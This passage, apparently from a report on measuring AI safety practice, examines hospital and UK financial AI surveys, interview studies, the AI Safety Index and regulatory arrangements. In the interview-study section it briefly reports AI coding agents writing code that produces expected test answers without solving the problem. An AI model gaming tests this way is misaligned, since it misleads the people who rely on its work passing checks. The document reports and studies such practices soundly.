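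Some changes in the hospital data seem to come from a few chains. Among for-profit hospitals that used predictive AI, the share reporting models they had developed themselves fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. It seems unlikely that so many hospitals scrapped their own models in a year. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of all hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% over the same period. A single large chain switching its answer to "don't know" could explain much of both changes.

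### Wording the questions and trying them out

The AHA asks what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". One respondent could count a week spent looking over a model's alarms as an evaluation, while another could count only a formal study of thousands of records. Because the question includes "or health system", a small rural hospital can truthfully count a model as evaluated if its parent organisation tested it at a large city hospital. A test elsewhere might be of little use for Epic's sepsis model, which needed very different alarm thresholds at different health systems.

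Another item covers "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that checked a model once, a month after installing it, gives the same answer as one that checks every week.

Questions about legal duties are even harder to word. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but doesn't give a number. If a survey asks companies whether they validate this requirement, one with a thorough test programme may say no because it has no legal definition to test against, while another may say yes because its lawyers have approved a document. The answers would be more comparable if the survey asked what each company measured, on how many cases and against what limit.

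Researchers can find many such problems by running a pilot, asking a few people from the target group to answer a draft and explain how they understood each question. A pilot might have revealed the possibly reversed scale in the questionnaire on AI incidents. But a pilot that includes only experts who share the researchers' vocabulary won't show how others misread the questions.

Even a well-funded survey can get inconsistent answers. In the 2025 hospital survey, 1,605 hospitals said they used predictive AI, but 1,712 ticked at least one use that *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) classifies as predictive. At least 107 hospitals therefore ticked such a use without saying they used predictive AI. One of the listed uses is help with reading medical images, which a respondent might reasonably not think of as prediction.

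### Confidentiality and reminders

A company that admits in writing to skipping safety tests creates evidence that a court or regulator could use against it. Researchers can promise to publish only totals, but respondents also care who receives their individual answers. The American Hospital Association sells its survey data, and researchers have matched hospitals' answers to their financial reports. A respondent who knows this has some reason to describe the hospital's testing too favorably.

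Randomised response gives respondents stronger protection. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin or from a truthful answer. If a share *p* of companies have skipped a required test, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. When 70% say yes, the estimate of *p* is 40%. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for a direct question.

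Reminders raise the response rate, and the AHA follows up with further mailings and phone calls. Comparing early and late replies can also give a hint about the organisations that never answer. If 70% of the companies that replied at once test whether their forklifts detect kneeling workers, but 50% of those that replied after a third reminder do, the companies that never replied may test even less. This is a guess, because companies that answer late may still differ from those that never answer.

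### What US hospitals reported

The AHA's technology survey received answers from 2,547 hospitals in 2023 (a response rate of 58%) and 2,253 in 2024 (51%). These figures leave out federal hospitals, such as those for military veterans, and specialised hospitals. Chang and colleagues report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few after installation.

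Independent hospitals tested their predictive AI much less than hospitals in multi-hospital systems did. In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. In 2023, the figures were 44% and 66%. The gap has clearly grown, although the fall among independent hospitals may be due to chance, since fewer than 200 of those in the 2024 sample used predictive AI.

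Hospitals that build their own models evaluate them more often. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* says this is likely because building and testing a model take similar skills. But hospitals that buy ready-made models have a greater need to test them locally.

Models for administrative work received less testing than models for predicting illness, although administrative models can also harm patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* gives an example from the University of California, San Francisco. A scheduling tool predicted which patients would miss appointments, partly from their ethnicity, financial status and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with a clinician. Staff noticed the problem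 and offered flexible appointments and help with transport instead.

### How the same answers became 61% and 80%

The government brief reports that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2023 evaluated it for accuracy and 73% for bias. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the same survey in the journal *Health Affairs* and reported 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Different samples don't explain the gap, because Nong's team counted 1,696 hospitals with predictive models, according to MedTech Dive, and the brief gives the same number. The government researcher Jordan Everson worked on both analyses.

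The form offered six answers: all models, most, some, few, none and "don't know". In their headline figures, Chang and colleagues count a hospital as evaluating its models if it answered anything from "few" to "all". Their chart shows that 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 17% had evaluated some or few. For bias, the shares were 44% and 29%. The *Health Affairs* figures are very close to the "all or most" shares, so Nong's team almost certainly did not count hospitals that had tested only some or few of their models. A later paper, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), summarises the 2023 result as slightly less than half of hospitals evaluating "consistently", which fits this explanation.

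Two percentage points of the accuracy gap remain. Chang and colleagues dropped hospitals that skipped the question. If Nong's team counted those hospitals as not evaluating, a skip rate of about 2% would be enough to lower the accuracy figure from just under 63% to 61%, and the bias figure could still round to 44%.

| Analysis | Models a hospital had to evaluate | Accuracy, 2023 | Bias, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | After installation, 2024 |
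|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | At least a few | 80% | 73% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Chang and colleagues | All or most | 63% | 44% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Nong and colleagues | Probably all or most | 61% | 44% | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | All or most | 63% | 45% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Everson and colleagues | All or most | – | – | 66% | 53% | 53% |

Whether testing became more common also depends on the definition. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated at least a few models barely changed, but the share that evaluated all or most of their models rose by eight percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Hospitals that already tested some models seem to have extended testing to more of them, while few hospitals began testing for the first time.

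Everson and colleagues' lower figures for 2024 have another cause. They took percentages of 1,752 hospitals, including some whose models weren't connected to patient records, while Chang and colleagues used 1,587. Multiplying each accuracy figure by its base gives about 1,150 hospitals in one case and 1,130 in the other. The two teams therefore counted nearly the same hospitals as testing and divided by different totals. (The multiplication is rough, because both teams gave some hospitals more weight than others.)

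The results also depend on how researchers count "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues seem to have kept them in the total for the evaluation questions. Since 82% of hospitals had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, only about 3% said they had evaluated none. If every hospital that didn't know had tested something, the true figure among respondents would be 97%. For the question on whether hospitals use predictive AI at all, Chang and colleagues removed the "don't know" answers. Everson and colleagues kept them, and their figures imply that 68% or 69% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to patient records in 2024, instead of 71%.

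The brief has no valid figure for monitoring in 2023 because, according to a note under the online chart, that year's survey didn't include a question about it. The printed chart shows zero for 2023, which doesn't mean that hospitals did no monitoring, and 79% for 2024. On the web page of ASTP, the federal health technology office that published the brief, a text description of the chart mistakenly gives the 79% for 2023.

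Comparisons with the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate, need similar care. In that survey, 81% of hospitals reported using some kind of AI, but only 57% reported predictive AI connected to patient records, down from 71% in 2024. Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" answers as not using it, but that explains only two or three points of the drop. Hospitals may also have put some tools in a different category than in 2024, because the new form told them to leave generative AI out of the machine-learning category and asked separately about models that weren't connected to patient records.

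### What the missing hospitals could change

Nearly half of the hospitals did not answer in 2024. The safest way to allow for them is to calculate what the result would be if none of them used predictive AI, and then if all of them did. With a response rate *r* and a share *p* among those who answered, the share among all hospitals must lie between these limits:

lowest = *rp*

highest = *rp* + (1 − *r*)

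With a 51% response rate and 71% of respondents reporting adoption, the survey on its own shows only that the share of all hospitals using predictive AI could be anywhere from 36% (0.51 × 0.71), if no nonrespondents use it, to 85% (36% + 49%), if they all do. The width of this range always equals the share of hospitals that didn't respond, so surveying more hospitals narrows it only if a larger share of them reply.

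The limits are slightly too narrow because some hospitals returned the form without a usable answer to this question. Only 2,080 of about 4,376 hospitals gave a usable answer, which widens the range to 34% to 86%. The usual margin of error for 2,080 independent answers is two percentage points. Survey reports often give only this margin, although it covers only chance variation among those who respond.

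For 2023, the same calculation gives a range of 38% to 80%. The ranges for the two years overlap almost completely, so without further assumptions the survey can't establish that adoption rose.

### What weighting assumes

Researchers get a much narrower estimate by giving more weight to the kinds of hospital that rarely answer. Huang and colleagues found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent, and such hospitals also use less AI. The government researchers estimated each hospital's chance of responding from its size, owner, region, teaching status, membership of a larger system, urban or rural location, and whether it had a cardiac intensive care unit. They then weighted each answer in inverse proportion to that chance.

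By Everson and colleagues' figures, about 55% of hospitals in larger systems answered the AI questions in 2024, compared with about 37% of independent hospitals. Weighting by system membership alone would therefore count each responding system hospital as about 1.8 hospitals and each responding independent hospital as about 2.7.

| | Share using predictive AI | Share of usable answers | Share of all hospitals |
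|---|---|---|---|
| In a larger system | 86% | 78% | 69% |
| Independent | 37% | 22% | 31% |

Weighting the adoption rates by share of all hospitals instead of share of answers lowers the combined rate from about 75% to 71%, the figure in the brief. This correction accounts for most of the effect of the full weighting.

Weighting relies on the assumption that hospitals that answered are similar, on average, to those that didn't, once they match on the listed characteristics. A small independent hospital in Kansas that ignored the form, for example, has to resemble the small independent hospitals in the region that returned it. This may not hold, because a chief information officer who is proud of the hospital's AI may be keener to answer, and one with too few staff to test models may also have too few to fill in surveys. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can't correct for such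 unmeasured differences.

If the hospitals that didn't answer are 10 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than similar ones that did, the true share is 71% − 0.49 × 10%, or about 66%. A difference of 20 points would lower it to about 61%. These figures are more realistic than the extreme limits, since it's very unlikely that none of the missing hospitals uses predictive AI. But the survey data aren't enough to determine which difference is right. To find out, researchers could choose 100 of the missing hospitals at random and follow up until nearly all have answered a few questions.

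The same doubt applies to testing, because hospitals that evaluate their models carefully may be more willing to answer questions about evaluation. If so, 82% is too high even as an estimate of the share of hospitals that have tested at least a few models.

### Banks and insurers in the UK

Since 2019 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, have surveyed firms about AI. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. In total, 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full version with detailed questions on AI agents (DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026)).

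While the survey was open, the lawyer Whittaker (2026) explained in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that it was voluntary and that the regulators encouraged all firms to complete it. Firms that use AI had more reason to take part. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so limits like those for hospitals would run from almost zero to almost 100%. The regulators describe the results as evidence about the participating firms.

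| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | – | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems rated high-materiality | – | 16% | 7% |

The 2024 survey of AI in UK financial services covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. High-materiality systems are those that a firm rates as especially important. The regulators warn that changes in respondents and questions limit comparisons between years.

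Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the number of high-materiality AI systems rose, even though their share of all reported systems fell from 16% to 7%. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled. Firms added many systems of lower materiality, and some of the increase may come from having more respondents.

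Ten firms accounted for 43% of reported systems, so figures based on systems depend heavily on those firms. If the ten had gone from buying a third of their systems to buying half, and no other firm had changed, the overall third-party share would have risen by about seven percentage points, compared with the actual rise of six points since 2024.

#### Policies and testing

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firmwide policy, set of principles or standard for AI. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews of their systems and testing for leakage. On these figures, at least four in ten of the firms had a policy but no ongoing monitoring.

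Firms may also overstate what they do. The published results are anonymous, but firms send their answers to their regulators. A bank has little to gain from admitting that it doesn't monitor its models, so the true share of firms that do may be below half.

#### Autonomy

DIGIT reports that 80% of firms in the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly for modest uses. It found that 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within set rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement as they act. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as making payments or trades.

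The 80% figure excludes the 91 firms that didn't complete the full survey. The share among all 196 respondents could range from 43%, if none of those 91 had agents, to 89%, if all of them did.

The 2024 and 2026 surveys can't show whether full autonomy has increased, because their 2% figures measure different things. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported the share of AI uses in which the system made decisions entirely on its own, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms. If 100 firms each have 50 AI systems, and one system in each firm is fully autonomous, then 2% of the systems are fully autonomous but 100% of the firms have one.

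#### Systems from outside suppliers

Firms report knowing much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. According to Wraight, 77% said they had deep knowledge of their own systems, but only 24% said the same of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. More than half had difficulty applying their usual methods for managing model risk to suppliers' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI.

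These answers are more believable than the ones about policies, because firms were admitting a weakness. They are also worrying, since suppliers now provide over half of the most important systems. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, but that question didn't separate bought systems from others, so it isn't a reliable baseline.

### An older survey of autonomous systems

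Surveys of engineers usually lack both a list like the AHA's and a regulator's influence over respondents. NASA and West Virginia University ran one such survey on autonomous systems, with data from 2019. It received 110 usable responses, and 56% of respondents said they specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions.

If all 110 answered that question and were a random sample, the true share would be between about 47% and 65%, allowing for the margin of error. Some of the other 44% may have tested the whole system without separately checking the parts that make decisions, which could miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions.

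The result is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2019 engineers had neither UL 4600 nor AMLAS to follow and few worked with large language models. Asking a similar group the same questions today would show whether practice has changed.

### Answers written by AI

Anyone repeating that survey now would have to guard against answers written by language models, which were hardly a problem in 2019. A model can complete a questionnaire in seconds, so if respondents are paid, someone with no experience of safety engineering can submit dozens of plausible forms. Such answers would probably resemble textbook advice and make industry practice look better than it is. For example, if 50 of 500 responses are AI-written and all claim thorough testing, while 40% of the genuine respondents test thoroughly, the survey result would be 46%.

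Some researchers now screen for AI-written answers, but automatic detectors make mistakes. If a detector catches 90% of the AI-written forms in this example and wrongly flags 5% of the 450 genuine ones, it removes 45 fake forms and about 22 genuine ones, so about a third of the deleted forms would be genuine. The detector could also wrongly flag some groups more often than others, such as engineers who describe their own work in a second language and use AI to correct their grammar.

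Checking who the respondents are is more reliable than judging their prose. Researchers can send each invitation to a verified work address, allow one reply per link and ask about a recent project in detail that an outsider would struggle to invent. They can also publish the results with and without suspicious answers, so readers can see whether the screening changes the conclusion. The hospital survey has some protection because the AHA invites named institutions, but a chief information officer could still use a chatbot to fill in the form.

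## Interview studies and reviews of company documents

Researchers can use a questionnaire to count the hospitals that test their AI models, but they need interviews to find out what each respondent meant by testing or why a team skipped it. They can also read and grade what companies publish, even when a company won't talk to them. Both methods give a fuller picture of individual companies than a survey does, but they depend on what those companies are willing to reveal.

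### How an interview study works

Suppose researchers want to know how companies decide that a driverless forklift can run with nobody on board.

1. They pick people who are likely to know, such as safety leads in different kinds of warehouse. This is purposive recruitment. They may also ask each interviewee to suggest others, which is snowball recruitment.
2. They write a guide of open questions and try it out on a few people. In a semi-structured interview, everyone gets the same main questions, but the interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer.
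3. They record and transcribe each conversation and remove names. Some researchers let interviewees correct the transcript.
4. They code the transcripts by attaching a short label to each relevant passage, such as "deadline pressure" or "no test data". They then group related codes into themes.
5. Two researchers code some of the transcripts separately and compare the results.
6. They stop when new interviews no longer produce new codes or themes, a point known as saturation.

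When a code is rare, two coders will agree on most passages by chance, because both leave most passages unlabelled. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the share of passages on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two coders each apply "deadline pressure" to 10 of 100 passages. By chance they would agree on about 82 passages (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, much lower than the 90% raw agreement might suggest. A high kappa shows that the coders apply the labels consistently, but they may still share a mistaken reading of what an interviewee meant.

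Saturation is also limited evidence that a study has found every practice. If one company in ten has an unusual way of approving releases, 18 randomly chosen interviews have a 15% chance of missing it. If one in 20 does, the chance is 40%. Snowball recruitment probably makes such gaps more likely, since people tend to recommend others who think as they do.

Interviews can explain how and why a team works as it does, but they can't show how common its practices are. If researchers chose 18 companies at random and found a practice at nine of them, the share of all companies with that practice could still be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. Even that range isn't justified if the researchers hand-picked the interviewees.

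### Four ways of trusting generative AI

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, asking how their organisations decide whether to trust generative AI. The study mainly concerns AI that helps engineers write and test software, although some interviewees discussed AI inside products. The study is relevant to high-consequence uses because an error by an AI coding tool can end up in a car or an aircraft system.

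Three research teams, in Sweden, Italy and the United States, interviewed people in fields such as telecoms, defence, cars, banking, aviation and government. They found interviewees through their own networks, other interviewees' recommendations and direct approaches to underrepresented industries. They used a language model to draft summaries and codes, checked the drafts, and settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, because the teams had used the interview guide in different ways.

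The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. They differed on how to establish that a system is trustworthy, and the researchers distinguish four approaches.

- Operational trust comes from results in use. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines measures how its plans turn out, as the company already did with older optimisation software that customers couldn't inspect. This works if bad results show up quickly and do little harm.
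- Engineering trust comes from staged tests, reviews and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles described breaking a customer's wish for one-button operation into about 250 parts, each of which the engineers had to take seriously.
- Statistical trust accepts that outputs vary and requires them to stay within an agreed margin of error. An architect of defence surveillance systems favours this approach, but said that customers struggle to define the margin.
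- Containment-based trust treats the model as untrustworthy and restricts what it can see and do. On one government's digital platform, the model never sees raw personal data.

Many organisations combine these approaches. A telecoms architect, for example, follows an engineering process but also wants one AI system to write the code and another to write the safeguards around it. A system that wrote both might base its tests on the code it had written rather than on what the code was supposed to do.

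Interviews can also reveal how a good process fails. The underwater consultant described a $5 million vehicle that went off course after its third obstacle in a controlled test before a fail-safe stopped it. Engineers had extended the vehicle's autonomy without repeating the earlier tests. A questionnaire could have missed this, because the company could still truthfully have reported that it used staged testing.

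#### Formal frameworks and improvised checks

Bosch and colleagues found that safety-critical companies had formal frameworks, set largely by regulators and standards bodies. One interviewee, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in about 11,000 years of operation. He also helps to develop ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. Yet he said that the field lacks the tools and methods to support a safety claim about such AI: "We don't have trustworthiness at all, actually". He therefore plans to collect evidence over the next four or five software releases, because one release will not provide enough.

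Companies that provide software services to other businesses have no comparable rules for most of their work, and they improvise. One interviewee said that AI output needs constant validation, but their company had no systematic way to do it. Another company treats the AI as a junior developer and has several models check each other's work. A third looks for AI agents that write code to produce the expected test answers without solving the problem. Several interviewees said that AI produces code faster than people can review it.

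The contrast is plausible, but some of it may come from the interviewers. The Swedish team interviewed five of the six people in safety-critical or regulated industries, the American team interviewed seven of the eight in software services, and the teams used the interview guide differently.

The researchers also hypothesise that organisations run into trouble when they give AI more authority than their testing, data controls, containment and human supervision can support. This is plausible, and several interviewees described such a mismatch, but the study has no accident or defect rates that could test it.

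### Checking interviews against a survey and incidents

Interviews, surveys and incident reports have different weaknesses, so researchers can use each to check the others, a method called triangulation. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* to study developers who build products on other organisations' ready-made models.

The researchers first interviewed 18 developers. Thirteen were recruited by contacting 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other five came from the researchers' own contacts. No new themes appeared after the thirteenth interview. The researchers then turned the themes into a questionnaire, which 86 developers completed after being screened for relevant experience. Two of the researchers also sorted all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms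 and near-harms, by the concerns raised in the interviews. In trial rounds, they reached a kappa (a measure of agreement between raters) of 0.71 before sorting the rest.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, out of 18 | Importance in the survey, out of 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
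| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unsafe content in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can fall under several concerns. Fine-tuning data is data developers use to train a ready-made model further for their own product.

Developers gave unintended use the lowest importance score of all the concerns, yet it contributed to nearly a third of the incidents. An example of such use is an employer letting software decide whom to dismiss, with no human check. Developers may be underestimating this danger. The low share of incidents attributed to data problems is harder to interpret, because a person who receives a biased answer can't tell whether bad training data caused it. The database also doesn't show how often each kind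 of system works without trouble.

#### Where practice lagged awareness

In the survey, 97% of respondents rated the content of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important, but practice was less consistent. Some interviewees tested a model's safety by asking it a few randomly chosen questions. Of the practices in the survey, respondents collected users' feedback about safety least often, and 12.8% never did so.

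According to Gao and colleagues, the weakest stage is the beginning of a project, when developers choose a model and think about what could go wrong. Only three of the 18 interviewees described examining the contents of datasets at this stage. Five looked into what was known about the model, and three considered who would use the product and what would be sensitive for them.

The survey can't confirm this finding because it didn't ask about any of these three early steps. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers left out practices that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned. The finding therefore rests on how few interviewees mentioned these steps, and some may have taken them without saying so. The incident analysis has a similar limitation, since the researchers sorted incidents only under concerns that interviewees had raised.

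The interviews suggest why practice varies. One developer's employer required encryption before anyone transferred a dataset, while a small team had only a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office. Developers also complained that rules were vague. For example, one rule banned "untrusted" software libraries without defining "untrusted".

Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with a lack of staff as the difficulty survey respondents felt most strongly. Writing clear documentation was also among the practices they followed least often, so their own users may face the same problem.

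Most of these developers worked on language software, and the researchers didn't select them for experience with dangerous applications. The gap between awareness and practice may be smaller in companies that have to satisfy a safety regulator.

### ISO/PAS 8800 in the car industry

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 people to find out whether car companies follow ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024. They then asked six others to judge two charts they had designed to help companies apply the specification. They did this work for a master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in partnership with IBM.

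Some interviewees knew the specification, but their organisations had few formal arrangements for following it. The specification is voluntary, and its authors expect to revise it, so a company that conforms now may have to redo much of the work. One participant called the relationship between such standards and the industry "a chicken and egg thing", because a standard needs mature technology, which itself needs a standard.

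The interviewees also described problems with ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in vehicles. Programmers sometimes finish a function before the safety team analyses its hazards, although the analysis should shape the design. Teams with frequent software releases can't rewrite the whole safety argument for each of thousands of updates. One participant said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires, and that auditors are usually reasonable about this.

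These admissions are valuable because safety engineers have good reason not to make them. However, two thirds of the first 12 interviewees worked in Sweden, and only four had jobs in system or functional safety. The others included AI researchers and business developers, who may not know everything their safety colleagues know.

Most participants had no practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, so much of what they said about the difficulty of compliance was based on ISO 26262. Companies that don't formally conform to ISO/PAS 8800 may still address AI safety through ISO 26262 and their own methods. The driver-assistance architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues gives some independent support for the view that practice is immature, but both studies have links to Chalmers and may have recruited participants from overlapping professional networks.

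Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld report a kappa of about 0.64 for each of the two rounds, based on two transcripts per round. They describe this agreement as substantial in one place and moderate in another.

### Grading companies from their documents

Researchers who can't get interviews can still examine safety policies, test reports, research papers and news coverage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this for nine developers of general-purpose AI models. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

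The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also sent the companies about 35 questions, mainly on subjects that companies seldom publish information about, such as protection for employees who report dangers. Five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall score on the US scale, where an A is 4.0.

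| Company | Score | Overall grade | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the text of the index but a C in the table. The C is consistent with the other grades, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute rounds down. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02, so the scores are more useful than the letters for comparing companies.

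The reviewers were most critical of plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and gave none of these plans a grade above D+. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Four of the nine companies had published no safety framework.

#### What the grades measure

The grades combine three things: what companies disclose, what they do, and what the reviewers think is important.

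Disclosure has a large influence on the scores. Companies get credit for publishing the instructions they give their models and for answering the institute's own questionnaire. The five companies that answered took the first five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but their answers also gave reviewers more to credit. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

Some indicators measure companies' practices more directly, such as results on outside safety tests and records of serious incidents. For much of the rest, the Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. The reviewers criticised all nine companies for not running experiments on how much their current flagship models help people cause harm. Nobody can tell from documents alone whether a company never ran such an experiment or ran one and kept it secret.

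Chinese companies face binding rules on security assessments, so they may have less reason to publish voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but each reviewer decided how much to allow for these rules.

The reviewers could also weigh the indicators within each area as they wished. Each area counts for a sixth of the total, although one has ten indicators and three have four. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within each area equally, an indicator in a four-indicator area counts two and a half times as much as one in the ten-indicator area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether a C came from agreement or from a mixture of As and Fs.

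According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who have serious concerns about advanced AI. Their criticisms may still be right, but a panel that considered catastrophe unlikely might have graded the same evidence differently. One indicator is whether a company supported a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which shows the company's policy position but little about how well it tests its products.

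Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises models that customers can download and modify, because those customers add the safety controls themselves. The objection has some merit for safeguards that depend on the customer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

The index is useful for checking whether a developer of general-purpose AI has published and kept its commitments, but not for judging a particular product built on its models.

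### Getting past secrecy and good impressions

Companies withhold information in interviews, as they do in surveys, because they fear competitors and lawsuits. Employees also want their work to look good. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out that many of their interviewees argue for compliance as part of their jobs, which may have led them to describe an ideal version of their work.

Interview studies usually keep participants anonymous. The two students promised not to name people or companies, and let participants edit their transcripts afterwards. This makes it safer to speak frankly, but interviewees can delete the most revealing passages, and outsiders can't check anonymous claims. The Future of Life Institute instead published companies' answers in full and asked them not to include anything confidential. Readers can compare those answers with other evidence, but a company is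 unlikely to admit a serious weakness publicly.

Researchers can also ask to see artefacts, the documents and records that a process leaves behind. Suppose 16 of 20 forklift companies say they test their models on kneeling workers, but only nine provide a dated test report. If the other four truthfully said they don't run this test, then between nine and 16 companies do, since some may have kept their reports secret. A redacted report would often be enough if it gave the date, software version, number of images and pass mark.

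Watching people work can reveal what they forget or prefer not to mention in interviews. An observer at a release meeting might see a manager approve a forklift while one test is still running. But observation takes time, and people may follow the rules more carefully while someone is watching. The Chalmers study did not include observation of development work or an audit of compliance documents, so it can't show how closely the interviewees' accounts matched what they did.

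Comparing a company's statements with its record requires less access to the company. The Future of Life Institute did this for whistleblowing, and the reviewers found that several companies' conduct didn't match their policies. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company, which the policy alone would not have revealed.

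## How regulators examine a company's safety evidence

Regulators, unlike researchers, can require companies to provide safety evidence, either before a product goes on sale or after something has gone wrong. Regulatory systems differ in what a company has to show and who examines the evidence.

| Arrangement | Example | What the company provides | Who checks it, and when | What happens afterwards |
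|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | US car safety standards | Its own declaration that the vehicle complies | The regulator, if it chooses to, after sale | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Type approval | UN rules on automated driving | A safety case, test evidence and a management system open to audit | A national approval authority, before sale | The manufacturer monitors its cars and reports serious events |
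| Review before sale | US medical devices | Test results, usually with a comparison to an older device | The Food and Drug Administration, before sale | Reports of injuries and malfunctions, inspections and recalls |
| Certification of product and process | European aircraft equipment | Plans, requirements, test results and development records | The aviation safety agency, during development | Reports of failures and compulsory repairs |
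| Licensing | US nuclear reactors | A safety analysis of the plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before operation | Inspections, and approval of major changes |
| Conformity assessment | High-risk AI in the European Union | Technical documents and a declaration of conformity | The company or a designated outside body, before sale | Monitoring, incident reports and official checks |

Bank supervisors mostly examine how a bank manages its models instead of approving each one.

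### Self-certification of cars in the United States

A US carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve them before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy and test vehicles, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

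The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none of them tests whether software can drive. A car with ordinary controls can therefore meet every standard however badly it drives itself. Makers of unusual vehicles, by contrast, may struggle to show that they comply, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined 81 standards to find where. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars. Changes like this make driverless cars easier to sell without adding any test of how they drive.

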